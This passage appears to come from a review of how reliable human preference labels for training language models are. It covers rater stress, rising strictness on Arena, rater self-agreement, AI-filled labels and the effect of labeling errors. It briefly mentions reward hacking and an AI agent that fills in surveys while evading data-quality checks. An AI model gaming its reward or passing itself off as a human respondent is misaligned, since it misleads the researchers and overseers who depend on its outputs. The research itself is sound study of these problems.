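Over longer periods, people's descriptions of what they want seem fairly stable. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated answers for PRISM two years earlier. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Even so, when participants reread their earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

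People may be inclined to agree with something they wrote themselves. Nearly half of participants made edits when given the chance, though most edits were small. People can also keep the same general preferences but apply them differently. Someone may still want "clear, honest answers" but have a much higher standard for what counts as clear. PRISM-X didn't repeat the original pairs, so it can't show whether participants would make the same choices again.

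### The rater state hypothesis

Changes in raters' strictness partly cancel in a large dataset when some raters become stricter and others more lenient, but not when working conditions push many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could do this. They propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and that give advice later.

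Their formula is the Bradley-Terry model with scores that depend on the rater's state, z:

P(A over B, in state z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA(z) − sB(z))))

A calm rater and a distressed one can therefore give the same two answers different scores. The reward model doesn't know which state produced a label, so it learns from the average. Suppose calm raters choose A with probability p, a fraction f of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing A by δ. The average chance of choosing A is then

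p + fδ

With p at 50%, f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, the average is 53%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that this gives A a reward advantage of about 0.12. If training uses a penalty weight β of 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives A about 77% of the time.

If strain shifts raters' choices in the same direction on average, it biases the labels even when raters don't influence one another. Collecting more labels would not remove this bias, just as it would not remove the bias from an unrepresentative pool of raters.

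Shared conditions also make raters' judgments less independent. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 20.9, so the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

The usual quality checks could miss such a bias, because raters who have all shifted in the same way will still agree with one another. A reward model trained on their labels will also do well on a test set they labelled.

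The evidence that strain affects preference labels is indirect and comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have described heavy workloads, disturbing material and little support. One crowd worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) needed to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech. Another said that a mood of "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" could lead them to label a post as not hateful. That mood would make a rater less sympathetic, not more sympathetic as the hypothesis predicts, so strain may not affect all raters' labels in the same way.

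Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for unconditional validation increases with their total exposure to distressing material. The other four concern the trained models:

- The sympathetic style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different conditions, should differ most on prompts about trauma.
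- On distress prompts, affected models should offer much more validation for each suggestion or referral.
- On borderline prompts, such as those that mention suicidal thoughts, affected models should offer support more often and give fewer stock refusals.

No one has properly tested any of this yet. The patterns in the models would be weak evidence anyway, because a company could deliberately train its model to be more sympathetic to people in distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept this and propose a pilot study on three public versions of Tülu 3, an open model, to check whether the style can be measured reliably. The pilot couldn't show an effect of human strain, partly because another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the new comparisons used to train Tülu 3.

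To test the prediction about raters, researchers would need individual records that companies keep private. Exposure to distressing material also builds up with experience, so to separate their effects, researchers would need to compare equally experienced raters who had seen different amounts of it. Ideally, they would assign the amount of exposure at random, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that such experiments could retraumatise raters and would need ethical review.

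## Harsher verdicts on models that did not change

Companies keep their raters' records private, but Arena has published its log of votes. Chen and colleagues used it to examine the familiar complaint that AI models get worse some time after release. Models sometimes do get worse, and Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than in March. But people would make the same complaint about an unchanged model if they had come to expect more. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need a model that stays the same and judges who don't know which model they are judging.

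### Finding models that stayed the same

The log covers 129 models from May 2023, just after Arena introduced the "both are bad" button, to August 2024. Of these, 33 were dated versions that their makers described as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 were open models with a single published set of weights. The other 23 had names that could refer to a model that changed over time, such as gemini-pro. The researchers dropped those 23, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of fixed models.

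The share of "both are bad" votes across all of Arena barely changed, going from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved a great deal. By the researchers' ratings, a typical model from the end of the period would score about 78% against one from the start.

The overall share of votes that reject both answers can stay flat or fall even as voters become harsher on the same models, if votes shift to stronger models. Suppose voters reject both answers 25% of the time for a weak pair of models and 10% of the time for a strong pair. If 80% of votes are on the weak pair, the overall rate is 22%. Some months later, the rates have risen to 30% and 15%, but 80% of votes are now on the strong pair, so the overall rate has dropped to 18%.

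To avoid this, the researchers used a regression with an effect for each pair:

chance of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + β × months since May 2023 + error

The pair's level accounts for everything constant about its two models, including how good they are, so β depends only on how verdicts on the same pair change over time.

A news story or a temporary fault on the site can push a whole week's votes in one direction, so votes from the same week are not independent even when they concern different models. The researchers allowed for correlation among votes on the same pair and among votes in the same week, which gave a standard error of 0.18 points for β. Allowing only for correlation within pairs would have given 0.07. Even 0.18 may be slightly too small, because the method treats shocks in different weeks as unrelated, and some news stories last longer than a week.

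### More rejections, but the same winners

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1%. In 2024 alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month.

Most pairs were on the site only briefly. The year 2024 accounts for 92% of the votes, and the typical vote was on a pair with about two months of votes. The long-run trend therefore combines data from many overlapping pairs. The trend was smaller, at 1.10 points a month, among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, and most of those pairs involved open models from 2023.

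A simpler check, without regression, compares the fourteen pairs of models that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. "Both are bad" became more common in all fourteen, and its average share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If each pair had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of all fourteen rising would be 1 in 16,384. The pairs shared models and voters, so the real odds are less extreme, but the result would still be very unlikely by chance.

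The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed about the same. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. The estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Over that year's 7.4 months of data, the stronger model's share could have moved by up to 1.9 points either way, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

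In 2023, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level. From December it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. There were few votes in those months, on a small set of early models, so the fall may not mean much. Still, the evidence that relative verdicts held steady comes from 2024.

Scores can change even when the ranking doesn't. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues counted each "both are bad" vote as half a win for both models, like a tie. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning two-thirds of decisive votes, but the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%. Its average result falls from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its lead shrinks from 83 points to 66 on Arena's scale. The stronger model still ranks first, but a reader might think the weaker one was catching up.

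### Who became harsher

Harsher verdicts could come from the same people changing or from stricter people arriving. The researchers tested both, always on fixed pairs:

| Comparison | Change in "both are bad" (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same identifier over time | +1.90 a month | 0.13 |
| Same identifier on the same pair | +2.30 a month | 0.68 |
| First recorded votes, by date of arrival | +1.25 a month | 0.13 |
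| Voters with at least ten earlier votes, against others in the same month | +2.56 | 0.31 |
| After meeting a stronger model, per 100 rating points | −0.11 | 0.09 |

The first comparison uses 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month, which make up 6% of identifiers but account for 29% of the votes. The second is the closest to an ideal test, but it includes just 11,642 votes and is much less precise. Both show that a change in who votes can't be the whole explanation.

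Newcomers to Arena became harsher too. For a given pair of models, a voter's first recorded vote was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" by August 2024 than in May 2023. These voters may well have already used chatbots elsewhere.

The two monthly trends give a rough estimate of the effect of practice. If later arrivals were otherwise similar to earlier ones, time on the site would account for 0.65 of the 1.90 points and calendar date for the other 1.25. But the log can't rule out that Arena attracted stricter people each month.

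The figure for experienced voters is weaker evidence of learning, because they chose to keep voting. When the researchers followed the same identifiers and adjusted for the number of earlier votes, they still found a rise of 1.50 points a month.

These results suggest that excluding returning raters would not solve the problem, because the trend among first votes is almost three-quarters as large as the overall trend. If a company replaced its entire pool with newcomers every three months, and they behaved like Arena's, each new pool would reject the same answers about 3.75 points more often than the last. Recruiting only people who have never used a chatbot might help, but they would poorly represent the people who do use one.

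### A reference that follows experience

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. People judge a thing against a reference level set by their past experience of similar things. A plain hotel room may delight someone who has stayed only in hostels but disappoint someone used to better hotels. As AI models improve, raters' reference level rises, so an unchanged model seems worse.

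The theory also fits the last row of the table. If a voter's reference is the average of 50 answers with a quality of 6 out of 10, one more answer with a quality of 9 raises it only to 6.06. Seeing one excellent model should therefore have little effect on the next verdict. Arena chooses which models a voter sees, so this test is closer to an experiment than the others, although it includes only people who stayed to vote again.

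The theory predicts the lack of a jump, but so do other explanations. Perhaps voters had read about better models, or had grown tired of the typical chatbot style. The average rating of Arena's models also rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months. An experiment could separate them by randomly giving people stronger or weaker models for a while and then asking them all to judge the same saved answers.

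### Could something else explain it?

People may have started asking harder questions. The log has no prompt text, but the researchers adjusted for each prompt's language, length and difficulty tags, and for whether it involved code or mathematics. One language model had assigned all the difficulty tags using the same criteria. After these adjustments, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. On easy English prompts with no follow-up, it was 1.30 points a month.

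Prompts could also have become harder in ways the tags missed. The researchers calculated that unrecorded features would have to distort the trend 36 times as much as recorded ones to account for all of it. That figure assumes that all prompt features together could explain at most 2.6% of the variation in votes on a given pair. If they could explain 10%, the figure falls to 2.7. Tags such as "complexity" are crude, so a ratio of 2.7 is much less reassuring than 36.

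Arena's prompts change over time. LMArena reported a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding in its 2025 data. Part of the increase in hard prompts may come from a new classifier, which identified 60% of hard prompts in a test, compared with 49% for the old one. Because the 2025 release includes the conversations, researchers could use it to compare verdicts on similar requests, which the earlier log does not allow.

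A fixed model can also give different answers if the company running it changes its settings or hidden instructions. In 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that it had. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool, and a bug later made the tool repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning. An instruction to keep answers short also reduced performance by 3% on one test. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback.

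The researchers looked for such changes on Arena by tracking the length of each model's answers. Only eight of the 40 models they checked were clearly stable. Answers from one dated version of GPT-4, for example, became about 4% shorter each month, though different prompts could have caused that. When both models in a pair were stable, "both are bad" verdicts still rose by 1.16 points a month, or by 0.97 if both were also dated versions. These figures are lower than the 1.71-point monthly rise, so changed settings could explain part of it, but the subsets also cover different models and months.

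Changes to the website don't seem to explain the rise in "both are bad" votes. Its developers made 56 edits to the voting page during the period, eleven of them major. Around the major edits, the share of these votes suddenly rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points, the same as around 36 dates when nothing major happened. Between edits, the share rose by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on which edits the researchers counted. Leaving out the last week of the log, when traffic surged and rejections jumped, lowers the main estimate to 1.56 points a month.

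The trend was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis that the researchers list for these checks, and statistically significant in 27. Its direction is well supported, but its size is uncertain, and some of the trend may come from prompts or settings.

### What the votes leave open

Because the identifiers are network addresses, a change in the votes from one address could mean that a different member of the household was voting. That would probably add noise more than it would create a steady upward trend.

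A vote also doesn't show why the voter rejected an answer. Voters might be demanding more of answers, or they might be reading more carefully and noticing mistakes they used to miss. Researchers could test which by planting errors in some answers. If voters spot more of these errors in June than in January, they are reading more closely, but if they spot the same number and reject more answers, their standards have risen.

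The log ends in August 2024, and more recent figures look quite different. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, a talk about Arena's data, Gostev (2026) reported that voters rejected both answers in about 17–20% of battles between the top 25 models before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate later fell to about 12%, and then to 9%.

The top 25 models kept changing, so this doesn't show that voters became more lenient. Voters' standards may have kept rising while the models improved even faster, or the standards may have levelled off. Gostev also warns that users' prompts and expectations have changed since the early days. Only repeated votes on fixed models could show how standards changed in 2025 and 2026.

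### Correcting for the drift

If standards rise for every model at once, verdicts on fixed models can serve as a baseline for the others. Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen fixed models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. "Both are bad" verdicts rose significantly for seventeen of them. A company tracking each model separately would have concluded that those seventeen had got worse.

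For each model, the researchers estimated how much verdicts had shifted each month, using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted those shifts from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. If the estimate had included the model's own pairs, any real decline in the model would have become part of the correction and partly cancelled itself. This re-anchoring cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

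Suppose a company tests two models in January and again in April, against the same fixed opponents each time. One model is unchanged, and the company has updated the other. The reference pairs contain neither model, and verdicts on them drift at Arena's average rate of 1.71 points a month:

| Share of "both are bad" | January | April | Apparent change | Change after re-anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
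| Reference pairs | 15.0% | 20.1% | +5.1 | 0 |
| Unchanged model | 17.0% | 22.1% | +5.1 | 0 |
| Updated model | 17.0% | 19.0% | +2.0 | −3.1 |

The update reduced rejections by about 3 points compared with what the old version would have received in April. Without the reference pairs, the unchanged model would seem about 5 points worse, and the update would seem to have done harm.

The correction's accuracy depends on its reference data. With 2,000 votes on the reference pairs in each month, the estimated shift of 5.1 points has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, even if all the votes are independent. With 200 votes in each month, the margin is about 7.4 points, larger than the estimated shift. Subtracting the shift also assumes that standards rise equally for every kind of answer. On Arena, the trend was similar for weak, middling and strong pairs of models, but a company whose users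 care mainly about code might need reference pairs tested on code.

Fixed models still answer new prompts, so a stricter reference would be a set of saved prompts and answers that raters judge again in each period. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) used this approach with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated six AI-generated research ideas and one idea from a published paper, then repeated the task a median of 23 days later. The published idea stayed the same, but an AI system trained on the first ratings chose the second set of AI ideas.

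The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher out of ten than the earlier ones. But the unchanged idea gained 0.44 points, so the apparent improvement disappeared after the correction. These raters may have become more lenient, but the margin of error on the 0.44 includes zero, so they may not have changed at all. The corrected result has a range from −0.77 to +0.45, which doesn't rule out a real improvement of 0.29. One repeated item per person was therefore too few to tell whether the system had helped.

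LMArena uses a different kind of anchor to compare scores over time. It fixes the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and measures the others against it. The scale is still relative, so this anchor can't correct absolute verdicts.

### Mixing labels from different dates

Training data can have the same problem when a company combines absolute labels from several rounds. Suppose raters accept 83% of answers in January and 73% of equally good answers in July, which is roughly the rate of drift on Arena. (Arena's voters reject pairs of answers, so these figures are only a guide for single answers.) A reward model whose score is the log-odds of acceptance would score the January answers about 0.6 higher. An answer that wins 64% of its comparisons has a lead of the same size.

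The error is then confounded with whatever else differs between the rounds. If the January answers came from a wordy model and the July answers from a concise one, the reward model could learn that people dislike concise answers. Having raters compare two answers shown together largely avoids this, unless their tastes change as well as their strictness.

Outsiders can rarely check whether this has happened. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), widely used RLHF datasets generally lack the repeated items or timing records needed to check.

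Removing all the drift would be a mistake if people's needs have changed. Someone who once asked a chatbot for rough code to tidy up may now want code that runs without any editing. If a company adjusted this person's labels back to the standards of 2023, it would train a model to meet needs the person no longer has. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) cites simulations in which people's preferences shifted but the reward model did not, which led to problems such as reward hacking, where a system earns high scores without doing what people want.

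Closer scrutiny is also worth keeping. If raters now notice false claims they used to miss, their newer labels are better, and the company should probably relabel the old answers instead of correcting the new labels. Drift caused by boredom or a passing fashion is a poorer guide to what a model should do.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting two measures, one with a fixed standard and one with a current standard. In the example above, the company would learn that its update had reduced users' rejection rate by 3.1 points and that the rate was nevertheless 2 points higher than in January.

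## How reliable a single preference label is

Some raters choose differently when they see the same pair of answers again only a few days later.

### Agreement, repeatability and correctness

Suppose Dana and Eli each compare the same two soup recipes written by a chatbot, and they agree that the longer one is better. A week later they compare the recipes again. Dana chooses the longer one again, but Eli chooses the shorter one. Researchers call a rater's consistency with their own earlier choices test-retest agreement, and here only Dana shows it. If the longer recipe tells the cook to boil the soup dry, both raters were wrong the first time, even though they agreed. If both recipes work, there may be no correct choice.

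Two raters with firm but opposite tastes will score high on consistency with their own earlier choices and low on agreement with each other.

Some agreement is luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Kappa was still 0, because someone who accepts everything will always agree that often with someone who rejects one pair in 200. Their agreement shows that both thought almost every pair was fine, but we can't tell from it whether they could spot the same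 bad one. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, makes a similar correction for larger groups of raters.

### What 73% agreement means

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points), and that a second, unscreened group agreed on 77.3% (±1.3 points), so the gap is probably real. If chance agreement was 50%, the kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance, were about 0.45 and 0.55.

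To turn agreement into accuracy, suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that each rater finds it with probability q, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If a is 0.726, the square root is 0.672 and q is 0.836, so agreement of 73% would mean each rater was right about 84% of the time. Agreement of 77% would mean about 87%. For 73% agreement, the equation also has a second solution, 16%, because raters who are usually wrong also tend to agree with each other.

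All three assumptions can fail. Many comparisons have no right answer. If 84% of raters firmly prefer detailed answers and 16% firmly prefer short ones, two raters picked at random will agree only about 73% of the time, even though neither has made a mistake.

Comparisons also differ in difficulty. If 45% are so obvious that everyone agrees and raters choose at random on the other 55%, agreement is again about 73%. Raters can also share mistakes. If two raters miss a false claim because the answer states it confidently, they agree but are both wrong, so their accuracy is lower than the formula suggests.

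InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in their training groups. Raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they differ only by chance, even a perfect predictor would match between 73% and 84% of individual labels. It would match about 73% if some comparisons are obvious and raters choose at random on the rest, and about 84% if all comparisons are equally hard. The reward models may therefore have been close to the highest accuracy the labels allowed, or well below it.

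### Agreement in recent datasets

Agreement in newer datasets varies widely, partly because the tasks differ and partly because some teams measure it after removing disagreements.

The highest figure, a kappa of 0.89, comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes 40,476 comparisons labelled by more than 6,400 people on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Three to five people judged each comparison. The team then kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped the comparison if even those were more than two points apart. If five people answer −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, for example, this method keeps the last three labels, which appear to agree, and discards those of the two people who strongly preferred the first answer. The kappa measures agreement only among the labels that were kept, so it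 doesn't show how often two new raters would agree.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) asked a small group of PhD students to choose between outputs using a stated criterion, and removed the 15% of samples on which they couldn't reach a consensus. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 randomly selected samples. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) asked raters to choose the better of two research proposals, which even experts might find hard.

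Three people judged each item in *SocialArena* (2026), choosing from four labels. All three agreed on 39.2% of items, two of the three on 52.5%, and none on 8.3%. *SocialArena* calls this a high level of consistency because random guessing would produce full agreement only 6.25% of the time. But two of an item's three raters, picked at random, would agree only about 57% of the time (39.2% + 52.5%/3).

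*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to compare answers to questions about scientific literature. A second expert with a similar background then judged 400 of those comparisons.

| Dataset | Two raters agree | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Not given | 0.89, after removing outliers |
| Zhao and colleagues | 82% | 0.76 |
| *Omni-Reward* | Not given | 0.70 |
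| *TaP* | Nearly 80% | Not given |
| *SocialArena* | 57% | 0.42 at most |
| *What Proves You Wrong* | Not given | 0.24 |

The chance-corrected figures are not strictly comparable. The top two use a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The *SocialArena* figure is correct only if raters used all four labels equally often. If they didn't, the true value is lower.

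### Asking the same person twice

Few studies show raters the same pair of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like chatbots to use remembered information about them, is an exception. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal details. Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

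On a second judgment, the raters preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68%. In the rest, they switched to the other answer or no longer had a preference. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 68% is at least 11 points, and the difference between strong and weak preferences could be chance. The team still acted on that difference by building and testing its reward model only on the "much better" judgments, which were 291 of the 821 it had kept.

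The formula for agreement between raters also applies when one rater judges the same comparison twice. If the two labels agreed 68% of the time, each would match the rater's more usual choice 80% of the time, and about one label in five would be a slip.

The researchers in Zhao's study were far more consistent, giving the same verdict 94% of the time when they judged again after at least two weeks. Each had published at least two papers and had an hour of training, which may have helped. Some may also have remembered their first verdict. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a rate in between. Its raters gave AI answers the same mark 82% of the time, but on only five repeated questions.

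Zhao and colleagues found that experts agreed with each other 82% of the time and with themselves 94% of the time. If experts had the same preferences and differed only through random slips, the two rates would be equal, so some of the disagreement probably comes from lasting differences between experts. The gap was 18 points in the humanities and social sciences (78% and 96%) and only four in healthcare (87% and 91%). The smaller gap makes sense if healthcare questions more often have a right answer, but with 100 questions per field, each figure has a margin of error of about four to eight points.

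Measuring how often raters agree with themselves need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but with 20 repeats, the margin of error for a rater with 80% self-agreement would be about 18 points, which is precise enough to identify someone who is guessing but not much else.

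### Whether raters have a preference at all

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart seemed to answer at random. He concluded that they had answered without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM's participants scored chatbot answers out of 100, and in PluriHarms 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI were.

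The same person scored very similar items at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). In the most striking case, a user wrote "Hello" and the reply was "Hi there! How can I help you today?" One participant scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Most of the 136 PRISM cases are weaker evidence than the greeting. Nearly all had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers, and people are entitled to score different answers differently. The researchers also required the same model, which left 44 cases, and classified those by hand:

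| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | The greeting |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Failure of the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

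The neutral reply could seem balanced one day and evasive the next, so the classification is plausible. But it depends heavily on the researchers' view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They report that all 18 cases of greetings and similar pleasantries showed no real opinion, which largely follows from how they defined the category. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these can't show how often people repeat their scores.

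They also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which seems to conflict with the overall rate of 19.9%. The higher figure probably comes from a much larger pool, since a robustness check with the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 pairs, of which 55% were inconsistent. PRISM participants scored several models' answers to the same opening prompt. Those answers probably make up most of the larger pool, and it would be normal for them to receive different scores.

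PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 comparisons involve only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers thought four of those pairs deserved different scores. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This is good evidence that wording can affect judgments, but it doesn't measure whether people give the same text the same score twice.

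Changes in a rater's scores also exaggerate changes in their choices. If a rater scores two answers 60 and 50 one day and 85 and 75 the next, both scores have risen by 25 points, but the rater would choose the first answer both times.

### The 18.6% of verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues' main evidence that inconsistency matters comes from PluriHarms. When they removed the more inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, so removing inconsistent raters would make the verdicts stricter.

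The researchers measured inconsistency without requiring anyone to judge the same request twice. They grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's scores. A careful rater who gives a mild privacy question 20 and a serious one 90 could therefore look inconsistent, while someone who scores every privacy question 80 looks reliable.

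Some verdicts would also flip whichever raters the researchers removed, because they simulated panels of five people and a close verdict can easily change with the panel. According to the appendix, 17 requests flipped with panels from the consistent half, but 11 flipped with panels from the inconsistent half. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how much of the change is due to inconsistency, but the paper doesn't report one. It also leaves open whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

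The paper's narrower claim, that some people give very different scores to identical text, is more convincing.

### Why labels vary

Unreliable labels have at least four causes, which repeated items and clearer instructions can help to separate:

| Cause | Same rater, same pair again | Different raters | After clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Choices change, even on easy pairs | Disagree, even on easy pairs | Little change |
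| Unclear criteria | Choices mostly stay the same | Disagree | Agreement rises |
| No opinion | Choices change, mainly on close or trivial pairs | Agree about as often as chance | Little change |
| Different values | Choices mostly stay the same | Disagree | Disagreement remains |

"Helpful" is a typical unclear criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can apply their own meaning consistently, so asking the same rater twice would not reveal that raters interpret the word differently.

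Raters can also pick up different habits from the companies that manage them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from Scale AI usually called one answer "better", while those from another vendor, Translated, more often saw little difference. Wang and colleagues suspect Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments. But the two vendors also worked on different prompts, so the answers may have differed more in one set than in the other.

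Differences in values are the only cause of disagreement between raters that a company should usually not try to remove. The Community Alignment dataset from Zhang and colleagues shows where people disagree because different raters judged some of the same items, but only repeated judgments from the same people can show that the disagreement is stable.

Screening raters by background probably won't identify the unreliable ones. Age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested explained almost none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency.

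### Labels that people did not choose themselves

A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice, or leave the whole job to an automated account. Wang and colleagues let raters search the internet but banned AI tools. Such a ban is hard to enforce. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) describes an AI agent that could fill in surveys with coherent, plausible answers and get past the usual checks for bad data. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response came from a human.

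Westwood showed that this kind of fraud is possible, but not that it is common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a later study that checked about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably hadn't written. At a 13th company, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. That company accounted for more than half of the suspicious responses, so the choice of supplier may matter more than the average rate.

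Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and it has an interest in showing that online samples are sound. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) also argue that Westwood overstates the danger and mixes up different risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another has advised it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

All this evidence concerns surveys. Rates among preference raters could be higher, because comparing long answers is tiring and a chatbot can do it in seconds. They could also be lower, because many companies know who their raters are and can dismiss them.

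AI-made labels would be hard to spot from agreement figures because they tend to raise agreement. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, while people agreed with each other less than 80% of the time. Suppose people agree with each other and with AI labels 73% of the time, and AI labels agree with each other 90% of the time. If half the labels secretly came from AI, overall agreement would rise from 73% to 77%.

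The labels would still represent people less well. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge predicted participants' choices only 59.6% of the time, even with access to their personal details. AI judges also favoured answers that used those details much more often than participants did. Zhao and colleagues found that the best AI judge they tested, OpenAI's o3, matched experts' choices 65.1% of the time. Newer models may do better, but when a rater submits a chatbot's choice, the label still doesn't record the rater's own preference.

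### What random errors do

Suppose a share p of raters' true preferences favour answer A, and a share e of all labels flip by mistake, whichever answer they favoured. The share of labels for A is then

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If e is 0.2, the rate suggested by the ten people who repeated their choices, an 80% preference looks like 68%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Larger gaps shrink proportionally more, so a much better answer can seem only moderately better. For example, a 95% preference looks like 77%, and its gap shrinks from 2.94 to 1.21.

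Errors also make it harder to tell which answer people prefer. The distance from an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows by the square of the inverse:

1 / (1 − 2e)² = 1 / 0.36 ≈ 2.8

Suppose the true preference is 55%, as it might be for two good models. Without errors, about 384 independent labels would make the margin of error small enough to rule out a tie. With an error rate e of 0.2, the preference looks like 53%, and the same test needs about 1,067 labels. Errors increase the number of labels needed by a larger factor when measuring the size of a strong preference. For an 80% preference, that factor is about 3.8, even if the error rate is known.

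As long as e is below one half and the same for every comparison, these errors don't change the order. Any true majority remains a majority, and a larger one still looks larger. But the trained model may be less decisive. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, and a true preference for answer A of 55%, it would give answer A 77% of the time instead of 88%.

Labeling errors can change the ranking of two models when error rates differ between comparisons. Suppose people truly prefer model A to a common opponent 80% of the time and model B to that opponent 70% of the time. Model A is tested on hard technical questions, where 30% of labels are flipped, and model B on easy ones, where 5% are. A's apparent win rate is then 62% and B's is 68%, so B looks better.

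### Errors that favour one kind of answer

Errors do more damage when they mostly go in one direction. Suppose 60% of raters' true preferences favour a short answer over a long one. Raters in a hurry mistake length for quality, so 25% of the labels that should go to the short answer go to the long one, while only 5% go the other way. The short answer's share is

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.47

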